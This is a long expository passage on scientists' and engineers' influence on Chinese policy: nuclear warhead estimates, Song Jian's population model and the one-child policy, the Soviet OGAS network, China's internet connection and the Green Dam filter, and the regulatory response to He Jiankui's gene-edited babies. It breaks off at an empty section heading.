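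Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads. American officials put the figure at roughly 200 in 2019 and expect more than 1,000 by 2030. Since 2020 China has built 320 missile silos in three northern desert fields. Kristensen and colleagues' total depends on the assumption that as many as 160 of the warheads are for these silos, although satellite images have not shown widespread loading. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that official American estimates are too low. But American intelligence has also made estimates that were much too high, such as its 1984 projection that China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994.

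The test ban limits how far China can improve its warheads, but not how many it can build. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 of the silos with DF-31-family missiles, whose warhead came partly out of the 1990s tests. The designers who asked to finish a small warhead before the ban therefore helped make today's expansion possible. Johnston wrote in the 1990s, in *Prospects for Chinese Nuclear Force Modernization*, that China already had the technical capacity to expand its nuclear forces two- or threefold. Whether it did would depend on its military doctrine, resources and arms-control commitments, and on American decisions. China has since become much richer, and its military thinking has moved closer to American and Russian practice.

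The Chinese government excludes many specialists from its deliberations on nuclear strategy, according to Zhao, a Chinese nuclear policy scholar who works in the United States. Even senior diplomats can be ill-informed about nuclear plans. In 2019 the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms-control department told a conference that launching missiles on warning of an attack would be incompatible with China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He apparently did not know that the military was working towards that capability.

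Specialists can safely defend the official policy in public. The government restated that policy in a November 2025 white paper as no first use and an arsenal at the minimum level that national security requires. Specialists have much less room to ask how large that minimum is, because the government has never published the number of its warheads and has barely acknowledged the silos. Zhao finds no one willing or permitted to question the reasons for the expansion in public. In 1988 a scientist from the programme could ask in a Chinese military magazine whether the country needed a particular bomb. Since the late 1990s the state has celebrated its weapons scientists as models of patriotism, which makes criticism from within their own community harder. Chinese experts still attend some meetings with Americans, but Hecker describes such talks as limited, and military and technical cooperation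 on nuclear matters as essentially nonexistent.

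## Missile scientists, demographers and China's one-child policy

China's weapons scientists also influenced policy unrelated to weapons. In the late 1970s the missile engineer Song Jian argued that the country faced a population disaster unless couples stopped at one child. In September 1980 the party leadership asked couples to do so, and the one-child policy lasted until the end of 2015. ThinkAdvisor's *China's One-Child Policy* (2014) quotes the sociologist Wang Feng calling the policy "a textbook example of bad science combined with bad politics". Scholars disagree about how much Song is to blame, because the politics had been moving toward a one-child limit before he became involved.

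### A missile engineer's model of population

Song had studied military science and control theory, the mathematics of steering a system such as a rocket towards a chosen state, in Moscow. During the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval that Mao Zedong began in 1966, the army moved him to a launch site in the Gobi Desert to keep him safe.

In 1975 Song visited the technical university in Twente, in the Netherlands, where Geert Jan Olsder, a young mathematician, had to look after him because the professor was away. As Olsder recalls in Waning's *How the Chinese one-child policy sprouted by chance at the UT*, the two ran out of conversation, and over a beer he described his group's work on an imaginary island with no migration and too many old people. The group wanted to find the birth rate that would correct the island's age structure as quickly as possible. Song was immediately interested.

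Some accounts trace Song's interest to a 1978 conference in Helsinki, where Olsder says they met again. The Seneca Effect's *Pixie Dust and Overpopulation* points out that Song's name does not appear in the proceedings, though he could have attended without giving a paper. The evidence for both meetings is mostly Olsder's memory. Olsder learned what Song had done with the idea only in 2008, when a journalist told him about *Just One Child* (2008), the anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh's history of how China's leaders chose the policy.

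Song's model sorts the population by age. Each year some people in every age group die and the rest become a year older. To find the number of births, the modeller takes the women of each age, multiplies them by the share of a lifetime's childbearing that usually happens at that age, and adds up the results. Multiplying that sum by the average number of children per woman, written β, gives the year's births:

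births = β × (w₁₅h₁₅ + w₁₆h₁₆ + … + w₄₉h₄₉)

Here w₂₀ is the number of women aged 20, and h₂₀ is the share of their children that women have at that age. Song could treat death rates and the timing of births as given. The government could try to change β, so β was the control variable, like the rudder of a missile. Greenhalgh told Marketplace (2010) that Song had "treated people like missiles".

In *On Stability Theory of Population Systems and Critical Fertility Rates of Women*, Song's group proved that the fertility rate β has a critical value, above which a population keeps growing and below which it shrinks. They put it at 2.17 for China. To keep the population steady, each woman must have, on average, one daughter who lives to have children herself. For example, if 48.5% of babies are girls and 95% of girls survive that long, women need an average of 1 ÷ (0.485 × 0.95) ≈ 2.17 children.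 The group said their formula ended decades of guesswork, but demographers had long used the same idea, called replacement fertility.

At three children per woman, each generation would be 3 ÷ 2.17, or about 1.38, times as large as the last. A century contains about 3.7 generations of 27 years, so the population would grow to 3.3 times its size. China had roughly a billion people, and so many of them were young that growth would be faster at first. Song calculated that the population would reach 4.26 billion by 2080, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Wenxuecity (2024) carried in Chinese.

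The arithmetic was sound, but it assumed that women would keep having three children each for a century. The fertility rate had already fallen from 5.81 in 1970 to 2.72 in 1978, according to Gu and Cai's (2011) paper for the United Nations. The model also left out the reasons people have children, such as wanting a son, and the move to the cities that later did much to lower the birth rate. Greenhalgh adds that China had no reliable population data at the time.

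Song's group also proposed an ideal population of 700 million or fewer by about 2080, which was less than China's population at the time. They drew on Western warnings that the world was running out of resources, especially *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome. This target mattered more than the growth forecast, because only a rate close to one child per woman would shrink the population that quickly. At two children per woman, each generation would be about 92% as large as the last, and China would still have far more than 700 million people in 2080. The strictest part of the policy therefore depended on a judgement, rather than a calculation, about how many people China ought to have.

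### Why the numbers persuaded

Song began sending reports to officials in late 1979. Few people in China could challenge them. Red Guards had persecuted social scientists during the Cultural Revolution, while military scientists had some protection. Song had computers and could run projections much faster than demographers could. He also had a powerful patron in Qian Xuesen, whom Mao had trusted on science.

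His conclusion also suited a target that leaders had already set. They wanted output per person to reach $1,000 by 2000, and later lowered this to $800. *China's Population Policy In Historical Context* (White, 2016) describes scientists telling them in 1979 that this required holding the population to 1.2 billion. An economy of $960 billion would give $800 each to 1.2 billion people but only $640 each to 1.5 billion, if the extra 300 million people added nothing to output. Babies born after 1980 would produce little by 2000, so the calculation made some sense for the leaders' deadline but much less for the decades after it.

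In early 1980 the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, published an article by some of the scientists proposing one child per couple. On 25 September the party's Central Committee asked for the same in an open letter to members of the party and its youth league. The committee warned that the population could reach 1.5 billion by 2000, and promised that in 30 years the pressure would ease and a different policy would become possible. Compliance was voluntary at first but soon became compulsory for most people.

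### What Song's group added

Greenhalgh makes the strongest case for Song's importance. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she argues that he redefined China's population problem, devised the one-child solution and persuaded leaders that it was the only option. Song made a similar claim in 1995, writing that his projections "shocked the scientific circles and politicians" and led to the policy, as quoted in FEE's *Why China Is Projected to Have Just 525 Million People by 2100* (2024).

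*Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes a government that needed much less persuading. From the early 1970s it ran a campaign under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". Couples had to marry late, wait at least four years between births, and stop at two children in cities or three in the countryside. Officials tracked women's menstrual cycles and pressed those with unauthorised pregnancies to have abortions. Much of the coercive system was in place before Song wrote about population. At least 70% of the fall in fertility between 1970 and the 2010s also came before 1980. According to White, urban women were having only about 1.5 children each by 1978.

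The leadership was considering a one-child limit as early as 1978, and Chen Muhua, the official newly in charge of birth control, pushed hard for it. FEE, an advocacy group, says without giving a source that Deng Xiaoping told British visitors about the policy in October 1979, before Song's first reports reached officials. Several provinces introduced one-child measures late that year. Even without Deng's remark, the chronology shows that Song did not put the issue on the agenda.

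He may still have helped decide how strict the policy would be. Liang Zhongtang, a teacher at the party school in Shanxi province, had proposed in 1979 that every couple be allowed two children if they married late and spaced the births. Late births lengthen the gap between generations, so fewer babies are born in any period even if each woman has the same number. Goodkind (2017), in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions*, notes that two researchers tested Liang's plan in 1985 and found that it would have kept China below 1.2 billion people in 2000.

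The leaders therefore turned down an alternative that met their own target. Liang argued for it in the key meetings and lost to Song. The most likely explanation is that Song's group made allowing two children look reckless by extending the time horizon from 2000 to 2080, and gave leaders who already leaned towards one child a scientific reason to insist on it. Whyte and colleagues have little respect for the projections but agree that they supplied a justification, and acknowledge that the decision itself remains obscure. Olsder thinks China would have adopted some such policy anyway, perhaps later or in a different form.

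The stricter policy caused immense suffering. In 1983 alone, doctors performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions. Yet fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s without a lasting fall, partly because a new marriage law made it easier to marry young. Ma Yingtong, a member of the family planning commission's expert panel, concluded that the tightening of 1980 had backfired.

The government says its birth limits prevented 400 million births. Whyte and colleagues trace the claim to a study that assumed that without the limits, birth rates would have followed their slow 1950 to 1970 trend indefinitely. They think economic growth explains most of the decline after 1980. Goodkind disagrees. By comparing China with similar countries, he estimates that birth limits since 1971 had reduced the population by 360 to 520 million by 2015, and that at the upper end the one-child policy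 accounted for 400 million. But he told *Science* that his projections have fertility jumping from 2.8 children per woman in 1979 to 4.0 in 1980 without the policy (*Analysis of China's one-child policy sparks uproar*, 2017). A jump that large is hard to believe after a decade of steep decline, even allowing for earlier marriages.

### The two-child trial in Yicheng

Liang kept arguing, and in 1985 the central government let him test his plan in Yicheng, a county in Shanxi whose leaders supported it. Women there could marry at 23 and men at 25, three years above the national minimum, and women could have a first child at 24 and a second at 30 (China Daily, 2011). Couples who had the second child too early paid a fine, which by 2007 was about a fifth of a typical couple's annual income for each year they were early, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese county reins in birth-rate*.

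The baby boom that local officials feared did not happen. Between 1982 and 2010 Yicheng's population grew by 22.8%, compared with 29.8% for China and 41.2% for Shanxi, according to China Daily (2013). More than 10,000 rural families chose not to have the second child they were allowed. The county had 101.6 men for every 100 women, against 105.2 nationally.

These comparisons make the trial look better than it was, because a county can also grow slowly if people move away. Qin and Wang dealt with this in *Too early or too late*. They combined data from Shanxi counties under the one-child policy into an artificial county that resembled Yicheng before 1985, then compared the two counties' birth rates after that. According to N-IUSSP's summary, *30 years of experience of the two-child policy in Yicheng, China*, birth rates rose in both until 1990 and were nearly the same. They later fell in both,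 but less in Yicheng, which ended up with about two more births a year for every 1,000 people. In a county of 311,000, that is roughly 600 extra babies a year.

Allowing a second child raised the birth rate slightly but did not cause the explosion Song had feared. Liang's plan still imposed fines and late marriage, and one local official admitted that some couples were having three or four children. But it achieved nearly the same result as the national policy with much less force. Other places ran similar trials, and by 2012 these areas had 8.4 million people and more than 20 years of results. The government did not extend the two-child rule to the whole country until 2016.

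### Why correction took decades

The open letter came less than a year after Song's first reports. The state also changed course fairly quickly when villagers resisted. Couples fled or bribed officials, some attacked the people enforcing the limits, and some killed newborn girls. In 1984 the leadership let most rural couples have a second child if the first was a daughter. Experts who objected to the policy had to wait another three decades for it to change.

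Around 2001 a group of scholars set out to end the one-child limit. Most worked within the system at first. In December 2005 Zeng Yi, a demographer at Peking University, published *论二孩晚育政策软着陆的必要性与可行性*, a plan for a gradual move to two children with late births. He warned of rapid ageing and a shrinking workforce, and argued that the rule allowing a second child only after a daughter, which covered 52.9% of the population, encouraged parents to prefer sons. In August 2012 critics went public with *An Urgent Call to Immediately Scrap the One Child Policy*, an open letter to the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership. The official in charge of family planning responded to the growing pressure by saying the policy would stay for the time being.

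The policy had also spoiled the data that critics needed. Parents and officials who exceeded their quotas had reason to hide births, so a low birth count could mean either few babies or many hidden ones. The demographer Guo Zhigang told Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, that when a 1992 survey found fewer than 1.6 children per woman, everyone assumed the survey was wrong. For nearly 20 years family planning officials insisted that the figure was about 1.8, while the census gave 1.2 and other surveys 1.3 or 1.4. Independent experts also overestimated the rate. Zeng's 2005 paper accepted a figure of 1.7 to 1.8, and he concluded only after the 2010 census, in an updated 2012 proposal, that most researchers had overestimated the number of hidden children. Wang, Gu and Cai (2016), in *The End of China's One-Child Policy*, blame parts of the academic community for misinforming the government.

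Even with perfect data, leaders could easily have missed the damage. Fertility fell below replacement in the early 1990s, but the population kept growing until 2022 because the large generations born before 1970 were still having children and living longer. Leaders who worried about crowding could look at the total population and see no reason to end the policy.

Many officials also depended on the policy for their jobs. Lee, in an article for the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, reports that the family planning bureaucracy had half a million employees and 85 million part-time workers. Local officials who missed their birth targets could lose a promotion or their post, whatever else they had achieved, so they had no reason to report that the targets were too strict. In 2008 a vice-minister said China would eventually scrap the policy, but the minister wanted to keep it through another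 decade of high births. The open letter's 30-year promise also gave defenders of the policy a reason to wait until 2010.

Meanwhile, Song had become a state councillor, a member of the Central Committee and president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. In 2010 he still called his advice correct and predicted that the population would not shrink until after 2035. Liang was still a critic from the provinces, and he is the subject of Sixth Tone's *Pioneer of Two-Child Policy Ignored for Three Decades*.

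In March 2013 the government merged the family planning commission into the health ministry. That November it allowed couples to have a second child if either partner was an only child, and in October 2015 it announced a two-child limit for everyone. Wang and colleagues think this came at least a decade too late. The demographers' arguments had been available throughout that decade, which suggests they mattered less than the commission's loss of independence. But leaders may have merged the commission because they had already decided to loosen the policy, in which case the demographers could have helped convince them.

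By August 2014 only 700,000 of the 11 million newly eligible couples had applied to have a second child. China allowed three children in 2021, but births still fell to 7.92 million in 2025 (Yi, 2026, *Can China reverse its demographic decline?*). Official planners had expected 14.33 million when the one-child policy ended. Zhang Junni of Peking University calculates in *China's Demographic Situation and Relevant Policy Recommendations* (2025) that China will have about 400 million people after 2083 if birth and death rates stay at their 2023 levels. That is less than a tenth of Song's forecast for 2080, which also assumed that birth rates would stay constant.

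## Computer networks: a Soviet plan refused, China's internet link and the Green Dam software

In 1962 the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov began proposing that his country's leaders use computers to manage the economy. His plan required rival ministries to share information that gave them power, and he was still arguing for it when he died in 1982. By contrast, when Song Jian offered China's leaders a mathematical way to manage their population in 1979, the government already had officials in place to enforce birth limits.

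### A computer network for the Soviet economy

Soviet planners set production targets and allotted supplies to factories across eleven time zones, mostly from paper reports that were old by the time they reached Moscow. Glushkov ran the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev. Cybernetics is the science of self-governing systems. In 1962 he began proposing a nationwide network, later known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System of Management. Benjamin Peters, an American historian of media, describes the design in his 2016 book *How Not to Network a Nation*. A computing centre in Moscow would connect over telephone lines to as many as 200 centres in large cities, and those would connect to about 20,000 terminals in factories and other workplaces. Each factory would enter its output and stocks, and planners in Moscow would adjust the plan to match.

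Such proposals were risky. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army computer specialist, wrote to Khrushchev suggesting that the military's computers also serve the civilian economy. His superiors intercepted the letter, and he lost his post and his party membership. Glushkov was a better politician. According to a review of *How Not to Network a Nation* on Danny Reviews, he built coalitions through personal favours and won over the Academy of Sciences' institute for mathematical economics. By 1970, New East Digital Archive reports, Brezhnev and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, had also promised him support.

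On 1 October 1970 Glushkov presented the plan to the Politburo. Marginal Revolution's *The Soviet internet* (2016) reprints Peters's account of the meeting. Brezhnev and Kosygin were absent. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued that simpler computers were enough, citing some he had seen in Minsk that switched on lights and music in hen houses to make the hens lay more eggs. Peters attributes Garbuzov's opposition to rivalry with the Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic data and stood to control the network. According to one rumour, Garbuzov had warned Kosygin beforehand that his ministry would sabotage the project if the statisticians kept control of it.

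The Politburo rejected only part of OGAS. It let ministries and factories build their own computerised management systems, but not the network that would have connected them. Each ministry kept its own data, so the plan lost the part that would have changed how the government worked.

Peters's conference paper *The Soviet Internet* (2016) blames the failure of the Soviet network plan on infighting among institutions that competed without rules. American researchers, by contrast, cooperated with state funding. In an extract on the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2016), he writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists". The paper sets aside two common explanations, technological backwardness and a culture of censorship. The Soviet armed forces had working computer networks, so Soviet engineers knew how to build one.

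The military networks do not fully rule out technical backwardness as a reason for the refusal, though. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers and the United States had 62,500. Glushkov estimated that OGAS would cost 20 billion roubles over 15 years, and a finance minister could have objected to that even with no grudge against the statisticians. But the Politburo approved the local systems, which also needed scarce computers. Rivalry better explains why it dropped the links between them.

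Glushkov had reached the top of the state with an idea that suited its ideology, since OGAS would have strengthened central planning. Evangelista's argument that centralised states carry out new ideas quickly applies only once a leader has given the order. Brezhnev and Kosygin had promised their support but were not there to give it, and without them the ministries bargained much as Chinese ministries do under fragmented authoritarianism. It is also doubtful that OGAS would have rescued the Soviet economy, because managers who wrote false figures on paper could have typed them into a terminal.

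### China's first full internet connection

Chinese scientists wanted computer links so that they could work with colleagues abroad. The Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing shared an experiment with the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center in California. According to Computerworld's *Networking a place in Chinese history*, the two at first exchanged messages over a dial-up connection through another American laboratory. They opened a faster satellite link in 1993.

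A second group, led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was building a network in Beijing to connect the academy's institutes with Peking and Tsinghua universities. A World Bank loan paid for much of the project but not for a link abroad. Hu Qiheng, a vice-president of the academy who chaired the project's administrative committee, persuaded the participants to find the money for the link themselves. She told the Internet Hall of Fame that the link was a "completely bottom-up, volunteer-driven task", and that the donors came from the academy, the science ministry and the national science foundation.

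Engineers tested the line for two weeks in March 1994. The link still did not open, and Hu (2009), in a speech in Beijing, blamed "non-technological obstacles" and some hidden interference. She needed consent from the Chinese and American governments. At home she reported to the State Council, China's cabinet, and won the agreement of leaders including Vice Premier Zou Jiahua. In April she travelled to Washington for a routine meeting of the two countries' joint committee on science and technology. There she met Neal Lane, the head of the National Science Foundation, which funded the main American internet network, and they agreed on a direct connection.

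China's internet link opened on 20 April 1994 over a line from the American company Sprint. It carried 64 kilobits a second, so a one-megabyte file would have taken about two minutes with no other traffic. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's First Internet Connection* (2024), the link made China the 77th country with a full internet connection.

Hu's group may not have been the first to connect. An internal document from early 1994 records the physicists' link to California as the first full connection, on 17 May, and CIO's *A brief history of the Internet in China* dates the academy's link to 24 May, a week later, rather than the official 20 April. On either date, the two groups of scientists connected within about five weeks of each other, so China would probably have connected in 1994 without Hu.

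Most of the evidence for Hu's role is her own account, but it is plausible and fairly modest. Zou was easy to persuade because he had headed a government body for computerising the economy since December 1993. The link cost the state almost nothing and took nothing away from any ministry. Hu could carry the request between the engineers, the cabinet and Washington, which sped up a decision that leaders were already inclined to make.

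### Rules and filters

The government began to regulate the new network almost at once. In February 1996 the State Council required all international traffic to pass through the telecommunications ministry's gateways, so officials had only a few points at which to monitor it. Chen and Zhu (2009) report in *Behind the "Green Dam"* that China had 670,000 internet users in 1997 and 338 million by June 2009. They write that control tightened from 2000, when the government issued rules for online bulletin boards and barred commercial websites from producing their own news. In 2003 the Ministry of Public Security launched the Golden Shield, a surveillance project that Chen and Zhu equate with the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering foreign traffic. The CAC, which now also leads on AI rules, later took over much of the regulation of online content.

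Engineers built the filtering. The OpenNet Initiative, a group of university researchers who test internet censorship, describes three methods in *China's Green Dam*. The network can give a user's computer a false address for a banned website, or refuse to carry traffic to a listed address. It can also search passing traffic for banned words. When a router finds one, it sends each computer a forged instruction to drop the connection, which appears to come from the other computer. The user sees what looks like an ordinary connection fault.

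Fang Binxing is the engineer Chinese people most associate with the Great Firewall, and newspapers have called him its father. He was a senior technical official at the national centre for computer emergencies from about 1999 to 2007, and then ran the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. In 2011 he told the newspaper *Global Times* that he kept six virtual private networks, tools for getting round the filter, to test whether they or the filter was winning. A student in Wuhan threw a shoe at him that May.

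Hu and Fang belonged to the same technical community and had very similar training, but they did not form an epistemic community with a shared policy aim. Leaders who wanted both a connection to the world and control over what came through it could find capable engineers for each job, and neither group of engineers had to persuade the leaders to give up the other aim.

### Green Dam

In 2009 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) tried to supplement the Great Firewall, which works inside the network, with a second filter on users' own computers. On 19 May it ordered manufacturers to supply a program called Green Dam-Youth Escort with every personal computer sold in China from 1 July, on the hard disk or on a disc. The ministry's stated aim was to protect children from pornography. It had paid two little-known companies 41.7 million yuan for a year's rights to the program,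 after a tender that gave bidders ten days to apply.

Manufacturers heard about the order in May, but the public learned of it from the *Wall Street Journal* on 8 June, and the ministry published it the next day. Chinese buyers had bought nearly 40 million computers in 2008, according to CECC's *Chinese Government Requires Censorship Software To Accompany Computers Sold After July 1* (2009). (CECC is a US government commission that monitors human rights and law in China.)

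On 11 June 2009, three computer scientists at the University of Michigan published *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (Wolchok, Yao and Halderman, 2009). They reported that any website a Green Dam user visited could take control of the user's computer, a flaw they had found in less than 12 hours.

Green Dam checked the address of every page a user opened against a list of banned sites. To do so, it copied the address into a fixed-size block of memory without making sure it would fit. A very long address spilled over into the neighbouring memory, where the computer keeps track of which instruction to run next. An attacker who carefully chose the part that spilled over could make the computer run his own instructions. Any website could attack its visitors this way by sending their browsers to a specially written address.

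The program also downloaded new lists of banned sites over an unencrypted connection and processed them just as unsafely, so anyone who could impersonate the update server could install software on every machine that updated automatically. Programming errors like these are common, but the order would have put them on tens of millions of new computers a year.

The developers quietly issued a corrected version on 13 June. It checked that the page address and the other parts of a request were each short enough, but not that they would fit together in the same block of memory. To use invented numbers, if the block held 1,000 characters, an address and a site name of 900 characters each would both pass the check but together overflow the block. The Michigan team found this flaw in just over an hour.

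Chinese engineers had also been testing the program. OpenNet Initiative considered a Chinese team's evaluation the most comprehensive public one, and noted that a leading Chinese antivirus program classed Green Dam as malicious software. Global Voices, a website that translates bloggers from around the world, described volunteers pooling their results in a shared online document. It also carried complaints, translated by the blog EastSouthWestNorth, from teachers whose schools already had the software. One found that the software closed a document containing an exam question about pupils playing "touch-ball". Another reported that the image filter, which looked for large areas of skin colour, had blocked a photograph of a piglet but let through photographs of naked African women.

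The filter also blocked political content. Chen and Zhu cite a count of 2,700 terms related to pornography and 6,500 related to politics on its lists. The count comes from *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper that has an interest in the result because of its ties to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. But the Michigan and OpenNet researchers both confirmed that the software blocked references to Falun Gong.

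Other Chinese critics objected on legal grounds. Two media and law scholars asked the State Council to withdraw the order, and a Beijing lawyer demanded a public hearing (Jia 2009, *Civil Society Reaction to the "Green Dam" Internet Filter Software*). On 12 June, The Christian Science Monitor's *China's censorship software found faulty* reported that the authorities had banned public criticism of the plan. The state-run *China Daily* still ran sceptical editorials. The critics were using Wang Shaoguang's reach-out route, which was open to them partly because their complaint was about bad software and children's computers.

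### Security flaw or trade dispute?

*Green Dam breached, patch-up in progress* (Cui, 2009) reported that as soon as the security problems came to light, MIIT told the developer to make the software safer, and that the developer threatened legal action against the Michigan researchers. The deadline was still unchanged on 23 June, 12 days after the Michigan report, when *Green Dam Deadline Remains Unchanged Despite U.S. Objections* (Claburn, 2009) quoted an official who said the government's position was the same.

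Foreign pressure then grew quickly. Nineteen trade associations had written to MIIT on 16 June, and American diplomats had raised the matter with the ministry by 22 June. On 24 June the US commerce secretary, Gary Locke, and the US trade representative, Ron Kirk, asked China to revoke the order and suggested it broke World Trade Organization rules on giving notice. Two days later 22 business groups appealed directly to Premier Wen Jiabao. McDonald (2009) called this highly unusual in *Companies appeal to China to drop Web filter plan*, because foreign companies normally avoid criticising Chinese policy in public.

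MIIT postponed the order on 30 June, hours before it was due to take effect. This was nearly three weeks after the security finding but only six days after the formal American protest, which suggests that trade pressure mattered more.

But the security finding had become part of the trade pressure. According to USTR (2009), Locke and Kirk's letter raised the software's security weaknesses, and the business groups' letter to Wen raised security and privacy. China's government could dismiss a complaint about censorship as interference, and it could have answered one about short notice by delaying the deadline a few months. The security flaw gave foreign governments, manufacturers and Chinese users an objection that officials could accept without discussing censorship.

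The best evidence for separating the two causes is a diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks later published. US Embassy Beijing's *Secretary Locke Discusses Bilateral Trade* (2009) records a 15 July meeting between Locke and China's commerce minister, Chen Deming. Chen said he had advised MIIT's minister, Li Yizhong, to delay the order because of both American concerns and "technical shortcomings".

Chen had a motive to stress the technical reason. He was talking to one of the Americans who had complained, and he would not have wanted China to seem to have given way. But he also mentioned the American concerns, and he was describing advice from one minister to another, which outsiders rarely hear about. The cable does not show whose tests he had in mind, so the Chinese engineers may deserve some of the credit that usually goes to Michigan. It also does not show whether his advice decided the matter.

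The order faced other pressures at the same time. The Finance Ministry said on 24 June that it had taken no part in buying the software, contradicting MIIT, and Chen and Zhu conclude that the order lacked the backing of the government as a whole. More than four in five respondents to online polls said they would not use the program, and some users were calling for a boycott of the internet on 1 July. MIIT said that manufacturers needed more time, although Acer was ready to supply the software. Li, Chan and colleagues mention intense international media attention in *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software*.

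If there had been no trade dispute, MIIT would probably have responded to the finding by shipping a patched version in July or soon afterwards, as it was preparing to do. Without the finding, the Americans would still have protested, but their case would have been weaker and the order's Chinese critics would have had less evidence. MIIT might still have delayed the order, but it would have been less likely to retreat fully.

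At first the government only delayed the scheme. On 2 July a state newspaper predicted that it would go ahead eventually, according to InternetNews' *China Paper Says Green Dam Only 'Matter of Time'* (2009). On 13 August Li Yizhong said that the plan had not been thoughtful enough and that the government would not force the software on ordinary consumers, though it would stay on computers in schools, internet cafes and other public places.

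Engineers' criticism got the faults repaired, helped delay the order and contributed to the government's decision to abandon a filter on every home computer, but it did not change the filter's purpose. In mid-June, after the Michigan report, the developer issued an update that stopped using blacklists copied from an American product. In OpenNet Initiative's tests, the updated program, probably by mistake, no longer blocked the pornographic sites the researchers tried. It still shut down browsers that opened political and religious pages, and the developer had added another form of a Falun Gong website's address to the blacklist. A memory error in the filter was an argument against that program only, and the Great Firewall, whose engineers were more careful, kept working as before.

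## Gene-edited babies and China's rules on biotechnology

On 26 November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third gene-edited child was born in 2019. No ministry wanted to defend He Jiankui against his colleagues' criticism, whereas the engineers who criticised Green Dam had faced a ministry with a program to defend. By March 2021 China had a civil law on research with human embryos and a criminal law against implanting edited ones. Chinese bioethicists had wanted stronger rules, but the government also had other reasons to write them.

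### The experiment and the rules it broke

He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, to target CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. The cell often makes small errors when it repairs the cut, and these can disable the gene. Some people, mostly of European origin, naturally have a version of CCR5 that is missing 32 DNA letters. According to the review article *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, one copy of this version slows the disease and two copies make a person much more resistant to HIV, though not to strains that enter cells through a different protein. The twins' edits did not match the natural version, so the evidence about it could not show whether the girls were protected.

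He Jiankui said he wanted to protect the children from HIV, which their father had. In *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident* (2019), the bioethicists Qiu Renzong, Lei Ruipeng and Zhai Xiaomei pointed out that even if the twins never caught HIV, nobody would know whether the editing was the reason. Nobody could estimate the risks to the girls, or to descendants who might inherit the changes, so the parents could not give informed consent.

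Provincial and city investigators reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had recruited eight couples using forged ethics review documents. China barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so his team had others take the blood tests in the participants' place, according to the official findings quoted in *Making sense of it all*, an ethics paper on the case.

Chinese rules already forbade the experiment. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) explains that guidelines issued by two ministries in December 2003 let researchers grow genetically modified embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days but banned implanting them. Technical standards for fertility clinics also banned genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. But the 2003 guidelines set no penalties. A clinic that broke the health ministry's rules on assisted reproduction risked a fine of up to 30,000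 yuan, about $4,300. No crime in the criminal code clearly covered what He Jiankui had done.

Supervision was weak too. Each institution's own ethics committee reviewed its research, and many members had other jobs there and no relevant training, according to Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. He Jiankui had even entered his study in a national database. No authority reviewed the entry, as Joy Zhang, a sociologist at the University of Kent, and Lei wrote in The Hastings Center's *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*

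In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui and two collaborators of practising medicine illegally, since none of them was qualified, and sentenced him to three years in prison. Some Chinese academics who condemned the experiment still thought the court had applied the law too broadly, because there was too little medical evidence of how badly the experiment had harmed the children.

### What the scientists asked for

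Later on the day of the announcement, 122 Chinese scientists published a joint statement, and hundreds more signed it over the next few days. They called experimenting directly on people "crazy" and said that the ethics review existed in name only, according to Reuters' *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims*. They also wanted the findings of any investigation made public, according to the English text in Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment*. Officials ordered an inquiry at almost the same time, so the statement probably did not cause it.

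The signatories were also protecting themselves. They complained that the affair was deeply unfair to the great majority of Chinese scientists, who obeyed the rules. China's genetics and stem-cell societies stressed that He Jiankui had acted as an individual. The Chinese Academy of Sciences also condemned the work, and in December its president, Bai Chunli, co-wrote an editorial in *Science* titled "Wake-up call from Hong Kong" with the heads of two American academies (Michigan Public, 2018).

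On 9 May 2019, Lei, Zhai, Zhu Wei and Qiu published detailed proposals in *Nature* under the title "Reboot ethics governance in China". According to Scientific American, they blamed a scientific culture that chased quick successes. Their article made six recommendations, which Zou and colleagues summarise as regulation, registration, monitoring, spreading information, education and preventing discrimination. It also listed 11 conditions that a society should meet before doctors edit embryos for pregnancy.

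Three of the four went further that summer in *Lessons From the He Jiankui Incident*. They wanted separate rules for each new technology, and they wanted provincial and national ethics committees, as well as the researcher's own institution, to approve each project before it began. They also asked scientists to publish early and negative results, because He Jiankui had never published his animal experiments and colleagues had no warning of where his work was heading.

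| Recommendation in *Nature*, May 2019 | What the state had done by 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer rules with penalties | Civil Code article (2020), criminal offence (2021), regulation on new biomedical technologies (2026) | Yes |
| Registration | Researchers must record studies in a national database (2023), and hospitals must file trials of new technologies with the health authorities (2026) | Partly, since filing is not approval |
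| Monitoring | Health authorities have filed trials assessed and can stop them (2026) | Mostly, but after seven years |
| Spreading information | Central policy on science ethics (2022), genome-editing guidelines (2024) | Mostly |
| Ethics education | Task force on university teaching (2022), required training for genome-editing researchers (2024) | On paper |
| Preventing discrimination | Nothing in the genome-editing guidelines | No |

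### Which measures were already under way

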